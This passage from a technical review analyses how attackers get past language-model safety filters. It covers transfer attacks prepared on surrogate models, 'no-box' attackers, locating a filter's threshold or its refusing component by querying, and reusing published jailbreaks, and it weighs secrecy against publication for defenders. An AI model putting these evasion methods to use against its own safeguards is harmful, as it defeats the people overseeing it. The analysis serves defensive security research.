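Li also used the tree-based surrogate to attack two conventional classifiers, one tree-based and one a small neural network. The table shows how often each target's classifications matched the surrogate's, and the range of average attack success rates across the five datasets.

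| Target | Agreement with the surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another tree-based classifier | 85–98% | 8–48% |
| A small neural network | 72–88% | 1–22% |
| Language models | 25–68% | 29–69% |

On two of the datasets, the language models were clearly the easiest targets, even though they were the least similar to the surrogate. On one of these datasets, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the language models and 8% of the time against the other tree-based classifier, which agreed with the surrogate on 93% of the traffic.

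The language models may simply have been sensitive to almost any change. Li tested this with random changes of the same size. They succeeded at least 70% as often as changes guided by the surrogate on both datasets (45.2% compared with 60.7% on one, and 8.9% compared with 12.6% on the other). When Li presented the traffic to the language model in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as guided ones.

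If random changes account for most of the attacks' effect, three very different surrogates would be expected to give similar results. In that case, the experiment is stronger evidence that these language models were fragile than that linear surrogates imitate them well. But the comparison with random changes covers only one language model and two datasets, and the 12.6% is hard to reconcile with the 46% that Li reports for the same model and dataset in the main results.

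Li also defines success more broadly than a safety filter's operator would. Any wrong label counts, even if the classifier mistakes one kind of attack for another and would still raise an alarm. An answer that matches none of the labels counts too. The success rate also includes altered harmless traffic that the model mislabeled. Li reports separate figures for malicious traffic, averaging between 39% and 78% depending on the dataset, but these also count confusion between types of attack. Li did not check that the altered malicious traffic would still do its damage.

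Defenders can still learn from the experiment that attacks can transfer to language models even when the attacker's surrogate is small, cheap and built on a different principle. A filter test could include the same random comparison, since restricting access to surrogates won't fix a filter that fails under random rewording.

### Two results on safety filters

Two published results on safety filters differ widely. McKenzie and colleagues prepared attacks on a proxy pipeline and achieved a 33% success rate with them against a test pipeline. But they chose among candidate attacks by checking them on the target's components, so the figure is not strictly a no-query result.

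An invented example shows how much such a check can matter. Suppose an attacker has prepared ten attacks, nine that would work on 5% of harmful tasks and one that would work on 33%. An attacker who chooses one at random expects to succeed on 7.8% of tasks. Finding out first which attack is best raises this to 33%. A transfer-only attacker could reach at least 33% by trying all ten attacks on every task, but would have to send ten times as many inputs, most of which would fail and might alert the operator. If the ten attacks were about equally good, the check would make little difference.

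*TransferBench* offers some evidence that checking is valuable. Brau and colleagues found that using the target only to check whether an attack had worked gave better results than using its responses to adjust the attack. McKenzie and colleagues' figure is therefore best read as the success rate of an attacker who has surrogates and some opportunity to check attacks against the target. A strict transfer-only attacker with the same candidates and one attempt per task could at best match that rate.

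The second result concerns attacks on availability, which have the opposite aim. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied filters that judge a user's picture and text together. Their attacker alters ordinary photographs so that a filter will judge them unsafe, then posts them online. When other people later use these pictures in harmless requests, the service refuses the requests.

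Shi and colleagues prepared attacks on each of four filters with public weights, then tested every attack on all four. The attacks succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on the target filter, but only 0.7–3.7% of the time on the other three. The filters blocked at most 0.4% of the same requests when the pictures were unaltered, so the attacks may have transferred slightly. But an operator whose filter already blocks 1% of harmless requests might not notice an effect that small.

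The success rate on the original filter is a white-box result, since the attacker had the filter's weights. A service that deploys one of these filters unchanged would face that rate, while a service with a different filter would face the much lower transfer rate, at least from this attack.

The 33% and 0.7–3.7% figures come from attackers with different goals, so results for other filters won't necessarily fall between them. One attacker wanted harmful answers and could check candidates on the target, while the other wanted false alarms and had no reason to make the attack transfer.

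### Different encoders

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to differences between the filters' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Their attack changes a picture so that one encoder represents it more like unsafe pictures. Another encoder represents pictures differently, so the same change may not make the picture resemble unsafe ones there.

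This is plausible, but they did not test it. A direct test would compare filters that share an encoder with filters that don't, while keeping the training data and labeling rules the same. The existing results include one partial comparison. Two of the four filters, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same project and have similar architectures, yet attacks on one succeeded less than 4% of the time on the other. This suggests that a common developer and a similar design are not enough for attacks to transfer.

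Attacks can still transfer between models with different encoders. Fenaux and colleagues tested image classifiers that had many different architectures and had learned their own representations of the pictures, yet attacks often transferred between them. These classifiers had the same classes and mostly the same training pictures, which may have led them to rely on similar features. The encoders of two safety filters, by contrast, may have learned from quite different collections of pictures.

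The filters also divide harmful content differently. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories of harm, LLaVA-Guard nine and ShieldVLM seven. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) names differences in representation and decision boundaries as the two main obstacles to transfer. Both were present in this experiment, so it cannot separate their effects. An operator who replaced only the encoder, or only the categories, could not assume that transfer would stay as low.

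### Model-specific noise or shared meaning

Shi and colleagues argue that the attack adds something closer to unsafe meaning than to noise that affects only one filter. They point out that the altered pictures triggered the filter even with user requests that the attacker had not anticipated. The attack also survived ordinary image processing fairly well. In one test it succeeded 78.4% of the time without processing, 71.2% after compression and 61.4% after the most effective kind of smoothing.

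These results show that the change is not especially fragile, but not that it affects other models in the same way. A person still sees an ordinary photograph, and the other three filters in effect treat it as one. The change seems to register as unsafe only in the representation of the filter under attack. Survival under compression is therefore not a sign that an attack will transfer, and compression alone can't be expected to stop an attacker who has the filter's weights.

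Li's traffic experiments more clearly contrast changes that work on one model with changes that work on many. One method repeatedly altered whichever single property most affected the surrogate, while another altered many properties together. On one dataset, the single-property method succeeded against the language models 0.5% of the time and the many-property method 54%. The many-property method did better against every language model on every dataset. Against the conventional classifiers, the single-property method clearly won only once, when the target agreed with the surrogate on 98% of the traffic. Li thinks the single-property method exploits details of the surrogate's decision boundary that only a near-copy would share.

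Attacks on text filters may have to rely more on shared meaning. Shi and colleagues' attacker only wants a refusal, so an altered photograph can be useful however the model behind the filter interprets it. A harmful text request must get past the filter and also make sense to the model, which favors attacks that exploit a blind spot in meaning over those that exploit a quirk of a single encoder. If filters share such blind spots, the 0.7–3.7% range understates how often transfer-only attacks succeed against text filters, but none of these experiments tests this directly.

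### The attacker's goal

Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker may be a rival company with its own filter. Such a company would prefer an attack that does not transfer, because altered photographs circulating online would otherwise cause false alarms on its own service too. The researchers therefore treat low transfer as an advantage, and their attack uses only one filter at a time. An attacker who wanted to disrupt many services would prepare the pictures on several filters together. The low transfer rates apply only to this attack, and the best available transfer-only attack may do considerably better.

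How easily an attack transfers also depends on the kind of error the attacker wants. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) cites an earlier image attack that caused an error of any kind in up to 87.9% of cases on some models, but produced a chosen error only about 20% of the time at best. An attacker who will accept any error can move the image out of its correct class in many directions, while a chosen error requires moving it into one particular class, which may lie in a different direction for each model.

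The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks may apply even to a safety filter, which has only two classes, because one class can be much broader than the other. Most pictures are harmless, and a filter may recognize the unsafe ones by a few specific patterns. To make a harmless picture look unsafe, the attacker would then have to produce one of those patterns, as in a targeted attack, whereas making an unsafe picture look harmless may only require disrupting the pattern already there. If this is right, attacks that hide harmful content should transfer more easily than attacks that cause false alarms, and a filter could do very well on Shi and colleagues' test while remaining vulnerable to the attacks its operator worries about most.

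## Attackers with no access to the filter or to a similar model

A no-access attacker cannot query the target filter or obtain a ready-made model trained for the same task, so they have no direct way to test an attack before using it. They may still have a few example inputs, a general-purpose model or published attacks.

### Three meanings of "no access"

Researchers call attackers without access "no-box", "hard no-box", "hard black-box" or "pure black-box". These labels cover at least three situations.

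Papers often describe transfer-only attackers, who cannot query the target but have a surrogate model, under other names such as "no-box". The "NoBox" attacker of *Adversarial Example Games* knows what family of models the target belongs to, holds data similar to the target's training data and can train a representative classifier from that family. In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use "no-box" for an attacker who has a pretrained surrogate but not the target's training data. *Q-FAKER* (2025) sets a similar problem for text classifiers, where the attacker has a surrogate trained on different data and gets a single attempt with one altered sentence.

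In other threat models, the attacker has only a few example inputs. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) assume that the attacker cannot query the target or obtain its training data or any model pretrained on that data, but can collect around 20 pictures. *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition with Skeleton-Motion-Informed Gradient* (2023) also assumes that the attacker has no labels for the examples.

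Under the strictest definition of no access, the attacker has only public information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) require an attack to use no model and no data in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, and they accept the 2020 work as no-box only "in a loose sense". For a safety filter, the nearest equivalent is an attacker who has read the operator's public documents and copies attacks that others have posted.

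### The no-box experiment of 2020

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on 20 pictures memorizes them and learns little that applies to other pictures. Li and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that takes in one picture and produces another. They picked one picture from each of two classes as a prototype and trained the network to produce the prototype of its input's class. The network can do this only by learning to tell the classes apart. On new pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best version was right 73.12% of the time, compared with 68.49% and 63.65% for two ordinary classifiers.

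The researchers then altered pictures, changing each pixel by up to 10% of its range, so that the network's output moved away from the correct prototype and towards the wrong one. They tested the altered pictures on eight ImageNet classifiers.

| Model used to prepare the attack | Pictures it learned from | Targets' average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
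| Autoencoder that copies its input | 20 | 57.78% |
| Autoencoder with one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
| Autoencoder with 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| Ready-made classifier | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Attacks prepared on the best small model did slightly more damage than attacks prepared on a ready-made classifier trained on the targets' own training set. This comparison probably overstates the small model's advantage, because Li and colleagues describe a second stage of refinement for their own attack but not for the one prepared on the ready-made classifier, and because an attacker with access to ready-made models could use several at once. Li and colleagues also permitted a change more than six times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues later used on ImageNet.

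A test on a commercial service that recognizes celebrities suggests how much the size of the change matters. Each attack used only ten face pictures. With changes of up to 10%, the service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% that the researchers achieved with a ready-made face-recognition model. With changes of up to 8%, accuracy fell to 33.67%, and the ready-made model did clearly better, lowering it to 21.85%.

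### Later results

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers without a surrogate model. They replaced some of a photograph's fine detail with that of a repeating geometric pattern, on the theory that image classifiers rely heavily on fine detail. With changes of up to 10%, the attack fooled ten ImageNet classifiers 98.13% of the time on average, compared with 68.74% for the best attack from 2020. With changes of up to 6.3%, it succeeded 88.67% of the time, about as often as the best transfer attack they tried (88.84%).

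However, the researchers chose the pattern and its density by comparing success rates on those same ten classifiers, which an attacker without access could not have done. A fairer figure comes from classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, which they attacked with largely the same settings. The attack caused errors on 38.85% of pictures, with changes of up to 3.9%. Among defended models, three that had trained on attacks prepared on several models made errors 57% of the time, while three with a different defence made errors 17% of the time, compared with 12% on unaltered pictures.

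In their survey, Suya and colleagues found only one attack that succeeded without queries, data or a pretrained model. It also changed the frequencies in a picture, which determine its fine detail. Such attacks have no obvious equivalent for text.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026) tested three "no-box" attacks on four face-recognition models and measured how similar an altered face remained to the original, where 1 means identical. With changes of up to 10%, an attack using a small surrogate trained for the purpose reduced the similarity to 0.401, and an attack on fine detail without any surrogate reduced it to 0.408. An attack prepared on CLIP, a general-purpose model that relates pictures to text, reduced it only to 0.636. The small surrogate was trained on 3,854 pictures, nearly 200 times as many as in the 2020 experiment, so the "no-box"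 label again covers attackers with quite different resources.

*MF-CLIP* also found that unmodified CLIP was a poor surrogate, worse than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. After the researchers tuned CLIP on labeled pictures from the target's subject area, attacks prepared on it lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 54 to 59 percentage points on average. Against targets trained to resist attacks, the drop was only 12 to 15 points. In both papers, some data from the right subject helped the attacker more than a large general model alone.

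Knowing the target's exact training data seems to help attackers less than one might expect. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most tests of transfer attacks train surrogates and targets on the same dataset. They instead trained four surrogates on pictures they collected from the internet. Attacks prepared on these surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by 58 to 61 points, compared with 72 points when the same four architectures were trained on the targets' own data and classes.

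In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 31 points for targets with two classes and by 50 points for targets with 25. These drops are not directly comparable, because a model reduced to guessing is still right half the time with two classes but only 4% of the time with 25. The smaller drop is therefore not necessarily reassuring for safety filters, most of which make a two-way decision.

### When a few examples become a surrogate

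The attacker in the 2020 experiment starts with no model but ends up with one, which Li and colleagues call a "substitute" and which the attacker uses exactly like any other surrogate. This attacker is therefore both "no-access", which describes what the attacker can obtain from others, and "transfer-only", which describes how the attacker prepares. The two terms exclude each other only if the attacker has no surrogate of any kind.

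Suya and colleagues sort attackers by the data they have. They list attacks that train a small surrogate on a few examples under "high-quality but insufficient data", and the attack that uses no surrogate under "no data". This leaves open how many examples an attacker can have before "no access" becomes misleading, since there is no natural cutoff between 20 pictures and 3,854.

A defender can withhold a filter's weights from attackers who would otherwise download them. But this doesn't stop an attacker who needs only 20 examples to train a surrogate, because anyone can write 20 requests that a filter ought to block and 20 that it ought to allow. The image experiments don't show whether a surrogate trained on so little text would be useful.

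Strictly speaking, few people who attack safety filters are no-access attackers, since anyone can download a published filter. The definition best fits attackers facing a filter for an unusual task, with no public counterpart, and people who could download a filter but don't know how to use one. The second group's lack of skill is only weak protection, because someone more capable can help them or publish an attack that needs no skill to use.

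### What the attacker still knows

An attacker without access to the filter or a similar model still knows the filter's task and can read the operator's usage policy. They also know what a harmful answer would look like, because they are trying to get one.

An attacker with no access to the filter can still use the fact that it has to let ordinary customers through. Suppose a filter blocks at most 1% of harmless requests, and 5% of harmless requests are about chemistry. Even if every false alarm were about chemistry, the filter would block at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of harmless chemistry requests. An attacker who guesses these figures can infer, without sending any requests, that at least 80% of harmless chemistry requests get through.

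The inference fails for rare subjects. If a subject makes up only 0.5% of harmless traffic, the filter could block every question about it and still stay under the 1% limit. An operator can therefore be very strict about a dangerous subject that few honest customers ask about without raising its overall false-positive rate much. It has less freedom with common subjects, and attackers know this, though they usually gain only an ordinary answer by getting an ordinary question through.

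### Copying published attacks

An attacker who copies a published attack benefits from its developer's access. If the developer queried the target filter to build the attack, the copier uses the results of those queries without sending any. If the developer built it on another company's filter, the attack still has to transfer to the target, but the copier doesn't need a surrogate model.

Publishing an attack adds it to S(A), the set of attacks that attacker A can carry out, for every A who reads about it. A defender therefore cannot dismiss an attacker merely for lacking skill or being unable to query the filter. Universal attacks are the most useful to copy, since a copier usually has a different question from the one in the published example.

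Published success rates poorly predict how well an attack will work when someone copies it. Suppose someone tries 1,000 attacks on one question and publishes the 20 that succeed. On a new question, those 20 may work nearly every time if they exploit a lasting gap in the filter, but they may do no better than the other 980 if they succeeded only because of some peculiarity of the original question. An attacker who copies them but cannot query the filter cannot tell which is true.

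The defender can find out which published attacks work by running them on the filter, and can add the successful ones to its training data. Someone who copies a published attack then doesn't know whether the defender has already fixed it. The defender has this advantage only if it finds the attack soon after publication, and doesn't have it if people share the attack privately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that an attacker who cannot probe the target has to construct inputs that fool most models. Defenders should therefore prioritize published attacks that have worked on several services, even if their own was not among them.

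### The arithmetic of untested attempts

Suppose an attacker prepares 100 inputs, each with a 2% chance of success, and submits them without adjusting any in response to the results. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If all 100 inputs depend on the same weakness, they succeed or fail together, and the probability stays at 2%. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how many separate weaknesses the inputs rely on. The figures in the table hold if each weakness has an independent 2% chance of being present and equal numbers of inputs depend on each.

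| Separate weaknesses | Chance that at least one input works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Every row has the same average, two successful inputs. With 100 separate weaknesses, one or a few inputs usually work. With a single weakness, usually none work, but one time in 50 they all do.

A hundred people who have never been in contact are likely to try more varied inputs than one person submitting 100, whose inputs probably rely on only a few separate weaknesses. If each of the hundred submits one input with a 2% chance of success, each may reasonably consider the attempt hopeless, but the defender faces up to an 87% chance of at least one breach. To bring that down to 10%, the defender would have to reduce each attacker's chance to about 0.1%.

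Attempts by unconnected attackers are not fully independent, because they all face the same filter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter has a serious gap, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the gap exists and no chance if it doesn't. The average chance of success per attempt is 2%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts works is only about 10%, and further attempts cannot raise it above that.

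Attackers who have never met may also have read the same forum. If all 100 copy one published attack on the same question, their attempts depend on a single weakness, so the 87% figure no longer applies. The 2% figure doesn't apply either, because people tend to copy attacks that have already worked somewhere. Copying also leaves the defender with less to repair, since closing the one shared gap stops every copy, whereas 100 unrelated attacks may exploit 100 different gaps.

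## How much secrecy protects a filter

Most of the attackers described so far lack something the operator keeps secret, such as the filter's weights, scores or training data. Security engineers distrust this kind of protection because secrets leak and attackers can often guess them. Operators may still have to rely on secrecy more than engineers would like, because many filters fail badly once an attacker has their weights.

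### Kerckhoffs's principle

The distrust of secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system being used." People who use a cipher still keep the key secret, but they can easily change it.

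Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can help, because an attacker must first work out how the system functions. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give designers a false sense of security and keeps out people who might have found and reported flaws.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers, asking researchers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) also argues that keeping a design secret does little to help the defender. Its example is a defence that hides useful gradients. Attackers can get round this defence by preparing the attack on another model.

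### What could serve as a filter's key

One objection is that a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key. According to Carlini and colleagues, a defender should be able to replace a legitimate secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system.

Leaked filter weights are harder to replace than a leaked cipher key. A new key makes the old one useless to an attacker, but retraining a filter takes time and money and may not restore the protection. A filter retrained on the same data and labeling rules will probably share many of its predecessor's weaknesses, for the same reasons that attacks transfer between separately trained models. Even if the weights stay secret, an attacker may be able to train a good substitute on the filter's responses.

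The operator can easily replace the threshold, but an attacker who has the weights and can write requests with suitable scores can quickly find the new one. If scores run from 0 to 1, locating it to within 0.001 takes only about ten queries. The operator also can't move the threshold far without blocking too many harmless requests or letting too many attacks through.

Carlini and colleagues do accept randomness as a secret if the defence draws it afresh for each input, even when the attacker knows the distribution. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes two ways to confuse attackers with randomness, one of which is a classifier that gives the correct answer with a probability of only 0.8. A safety filter that did this would block a fifth of harmless requests, and an attacker could defeat it by repeating requests. A harmful request sent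 five times would get through at least once 67% of the time, and a majority of the five responses would be correct 94% of the time.

The other method picks a classifier at random from a collection. Suppose an operator has five filters and an attack gets past only one of them. Random choice stops the attack four times in five, but an attacker who can resend it needs only five attempts on average. Random choice therefore helps most against attackers who get a single attempt. Running all five filters on every request would stop the attack every time, but it would take five times the computation and produce up to five times the false positives.

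*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) tries to protect an image classifier with a secret key, as in cryptography. It considers an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and sees the classifier's outputs, but doesn't have the key to a secret component. It does not address white-box attackers. Such a key might make a surrogate's gradients less useful, but it could not fix a gap in a filter's labeling rules.

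Some recent filters rely on a written policy, which is much easier to replace than a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that reads the policy together with the content it judges. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and can update the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. But a policy affects only what the filter blocks, which customers can observe, and operators usually publish their rules anyway.

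The objection is therefore right that a filter has no good key, but Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to filters. The lack of a good key means that a leak does lasting damage and that an operator should expect less protection from a filter than from a cipher.

### A game about one secret

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) challenges the principle that a system must resist any well-informed attacker, pointing out that this requirement makes security look like a game biased in the attacker's favor. Fenaux and colleagues analyze a small game of this kind, using their transfer measurements on image classifiers.

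The defender chooses whether to deploy a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses whether to prepare the attack on a defended or an undefended surrogate. Neither sees the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, which the defender wants to minimize. The payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of the nine attacks, are as follows.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
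|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Each side would change its choice if it could predict the other's. If the defender always deploys a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. The defender could then lower this slightly, to 34.84, by deploying an undefended model. But the attacker could respond with an undefended surrogate and get 58.16, which would give the defender a strong reason to switch back.

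The defender can avoid being predictable by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of deploying an undefended model. The attacker's expected payoff is then

with an undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

with a defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher payoff, so the defender wants to make the higher of the two as low as possible. The first payoff rises with q and the second falls, so the best q is where they are equal:

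30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

29.72q = 6.40

q ≈ 0.2153.

The defender should therefore deploy an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker's payoff is then 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.2153, or about 36.07, with either surrogate, and this is the value of the game. The attacker should use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, by the same method.

If the defender has to reveal the choice before the attacker moves, the defender deploys a defended model, because that gives the attacker 36.41% instead of the 58.16% an undefended model would give. Keeping the choice secret lowers the attacker's result by another 0.34 percentage points.

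Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for all nine attacks, using both image datasets. Secrecy made no difference in 7 of the 18 cases, and its largest benefit was 1.04 points. When they let the attacker choose among attacks as well as surrogates, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

### What the game does not measure

Even the 0.34-point advantage does not depend on hiding the defender's design. Fenaux and colleagues require a transparent defender to commit to one type of model. But a defender who announced the whole procedure, including the 21.53%, and kept only the result of each draw secret would still limit the attacker to 36.07, because neither surrogate can do better against that mixture. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of defense, which uses fresh randomness with a known distribution. The small advantage therefore comes from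 being unpredictable, which is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The gain also depends on counting errors that the models make without any attack. The defended models misclassify 28.34% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and the undefended ones 24.22%. If the payoffs for VNI-FGSM counted only the errors that the attack adds, they would be:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
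|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended | 10.62 | 8.07 |

The defended model is now better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender would always deploy it and gain nothing from secrecy. For this attack, though not for every attack in the study, the benefit of sometimes deploying an undefended model comes entirely from its better ordinary accuracy.

Secrecy protects more against attackers who reason badly. If the defender secretly deploys a defended model every time and the attacker wrongly expects an undefended one, the attacker gets 30.01 instead of 36.41, a loss of 6.40 points. The defender can't count on this mistake, because attackers have good reason to expect a company worried about attacks to defend its model.

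Fenaux and colleagues present their result as an indicator of a general trade-off between transparency and security. However, their game offers little evidence about most of what an operator might hide, because its secret and transparent versions differ only in whether the attacker knows if the target is defended. In both versions, the attacker lacks the target's weights and prepares on models built for the same image datasets as the target, so the experiment doesn't test secrecy about weights or training data.

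Earlier experiments suggest that those secrets protect a filter much more. Hiding an image filter's weights made a difference of more than 70 points against the false-alarm attacks by Shi and colleagues, provided the operator was not using a filter that anyone could download. Hiding the training data made a difference of 11 to 14 points against the image attacks by Jalwana and colleagues. These figures come from different models and goals, so they can't be added together or applied directly to a text filter.

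### Withholding weights and training on private data

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that operators tightly control access to a pipeline's filters. Operators should also avoid exposing closely related filters, whether by publishing their weights or offering them as a moderation service. These measures deny attackers white-box access and some of the best surrogates.

Keeping a filter secret causes problems for customers who need to run it on their own machines, perhaps because they can't send private messages to another company. Outside researchers also have to ask for access, and the operator may refuse. An operator that already sells a moderation service would have to close it, or build and maintain a different filter for its own pipeline.

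It is unclear how different the two filters need to be, because attacks may transfer poorly even between filters from the same project. An operator has both filters, so before publishing anything it can measure how often attacks on one work on the other.

McKenzie and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the filter on a private dataset, or building it from a pretrained model that isn't public. With a private dataset, the operator has to collect and label its own examples. OpenAI says that developers manually curate thousands of examples to train an ordinary safety classifier, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model. A small operator that gave up public data might end up with a less accurate filter.

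Private training data protects a filter only if it changes which mistakes the filter makes, and it may not if the operator follows the same labeling rules as everyone else. Adding examples on subjects that public datasets cover poorly would probably help more than collecting another large set of requests like those already in them.

### Hiding which component refused

The other measures are meant to prevent an attacker from learning which component blocked a request. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that the API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed this directly, and that an attacker could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5 from indirect signs across successive queries. They recommend making all refusals look similar, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request.

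Hiding why a request failed makes the service less helpful to honest customers. Someone whose harmless request triggered a filter can't tell whether to reword it, appeal or give up, and a company building a product on the service can't easily find out why its requests fail. The operator could record the real reason and disclose it on appeal, but attackers could also appeal to learn it.

Streaming makes it harder to hide which safeguard stopped an answer. If a service shows an answer as the model writes it and the output filter cuts it off halfway, the user can rule out the input filter and an immediate refusal by the model. To prevent this, the operator would have to hold back each answer until the output filter had checked all of it, and every user would wait longer for the first word.

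McKenzie and colleagues propose running every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it, to hide differences in timing. If the input filter blocks 1% of requests, and these are about as long as the others, the main model's workload rises by roughly 1%. An attacker could increase it further by sending many requests that are certain to be blocked, but a rate limit would restrict how many they could send.

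Running both filters on every request takes much more computing if the operator would otherwise use a small filter to decide which requests need a large one. OpenAI uses this kind of selection in areas such as biology, where small classifiers choose content for a larger reasoning model to review. It reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. For example, suppose the small filter uses 1 unit of computing per request, the large one uses 50, and 5% of requests go on to the large one. The average is 3.5 units per request. Running both filters on every request would use 51 units, nearly 15 times as much.

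Delaying only the refusals would add less overhead. The operator could measure how long the main model usually takes to refuse and hold the input filter's refusals for similarly varied times. Honest customers would notice the delay only when the filter blocked them by mistake. The match would be imperfect because response times also depend on the length of the request and how busy the service is, and a patient attacker might still tell the two kinds of refusal apart by averaging over many requests.

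Nobody has measured how much these two protections help on their own. McKenzie and colleagues succeeded on 71% of harmful tasks using black-box access that revealed which component had blocked each request, along with about 500 hours of computing on specialized processors. Their transfer attack, which did not use information about the blocking component, succeeded on 33%. The gap can't be attributed to hidden refusals alone, because the researchers also prepared the two attacks differently. Hiding which component blocked a request doesn't stop an attacker from preparing on surrogates.

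### What publication buys

An operator that publishes its filter gets more people looking for flaws. Hall and colleagues call this the "many eyes" theory. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says openness improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws that are found.

Researchers have done this kind of study on published safety filters. McKenzie and colleagues built pipelines from existing open-weight filters and tried three known attacks on them. Many of the pipelines did very poorly, even with thresholds strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. A general-purpose Google model, given instructions and a few examples, outperformed ShieldGemma, a filter Google had built by fine-tuning that same model. GuardBench, a separate benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares filters on 40 datasets. IBM Research's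 *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* calls it the first independent benchmark of such models and reports that IBM's filters hold six of the top ten places.

Fixing a published filter is harder than fixing an ordinary program. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot update the copies other companies are running, and some of those companies may have built new filters on the faulty one. Hall and colleagues add that revealing the measure a system optimizes can make the system less useful, because people start to game the measure. They don't think this problem has a good analogue in security research. A filter's score is an extreme case of this problem, since an attacker with the weights can keep rewriting a request until its score falls.

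Outsiders can test a filter even if its operator keeps the weights private. The operator can give selected researchers private access, pay for reported flaws or invite anyone to test the live service. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage such research, so an operator that keeps its weights private should at least permit it. A weakness of private access is that the operator chooses the testers and may be able to restrict what they publish.

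Shared improvement does depend more on publication. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) aimed to produce filters that run on ordinary processors, where existing ones take on the order of seconds to respond. It used Meta's Llama Guard 3 as a teacher, a model whose judgments smaller models learn to imitate, and trained on data from WildGuardMix, a dataset released with another filter. This research would have been much harder if neither the teacher nor the dataset had been public. An attacker could follow the same recipe to build a cheap surrogate, which would probably work best against filters built from the same teacher and data.

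Developers can publish some details of a filter and withhold others. The approach that Hall and colleagues favor allows this. Sharma and colleagues published how they had trained Anthropic's filters but did not release the weights. Researchers can therefore learn from the method and criticize it, while attackers still have to build their own surrogates.

### Open filters and public services in 2026

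Several large companies have published filters that anyone can download. The table lists some of them and two services that accept queries from outsiders.

| Filter or service | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Weights, with 1 or 8 billion parameters |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Weights, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters for text and 4 billion for images |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Weights, including versions with 5 and 8 billion parameters |
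| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Weights, with 20 or 120 billion parameters |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | Weights, with 3 billion parameters |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | Responses to queries |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw, part of Google) | Responses to queries, until December 31, 2026 |

OpenAI's releases go against the advice to withhold models closely related to a deployed filter. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says the small classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner are like those in its Moderation API. Both stages of that part of its pipeline therefore have a public counterpart. The announcement doesn't address whether attacks prepared on these counterparts would work on the real pipeline.

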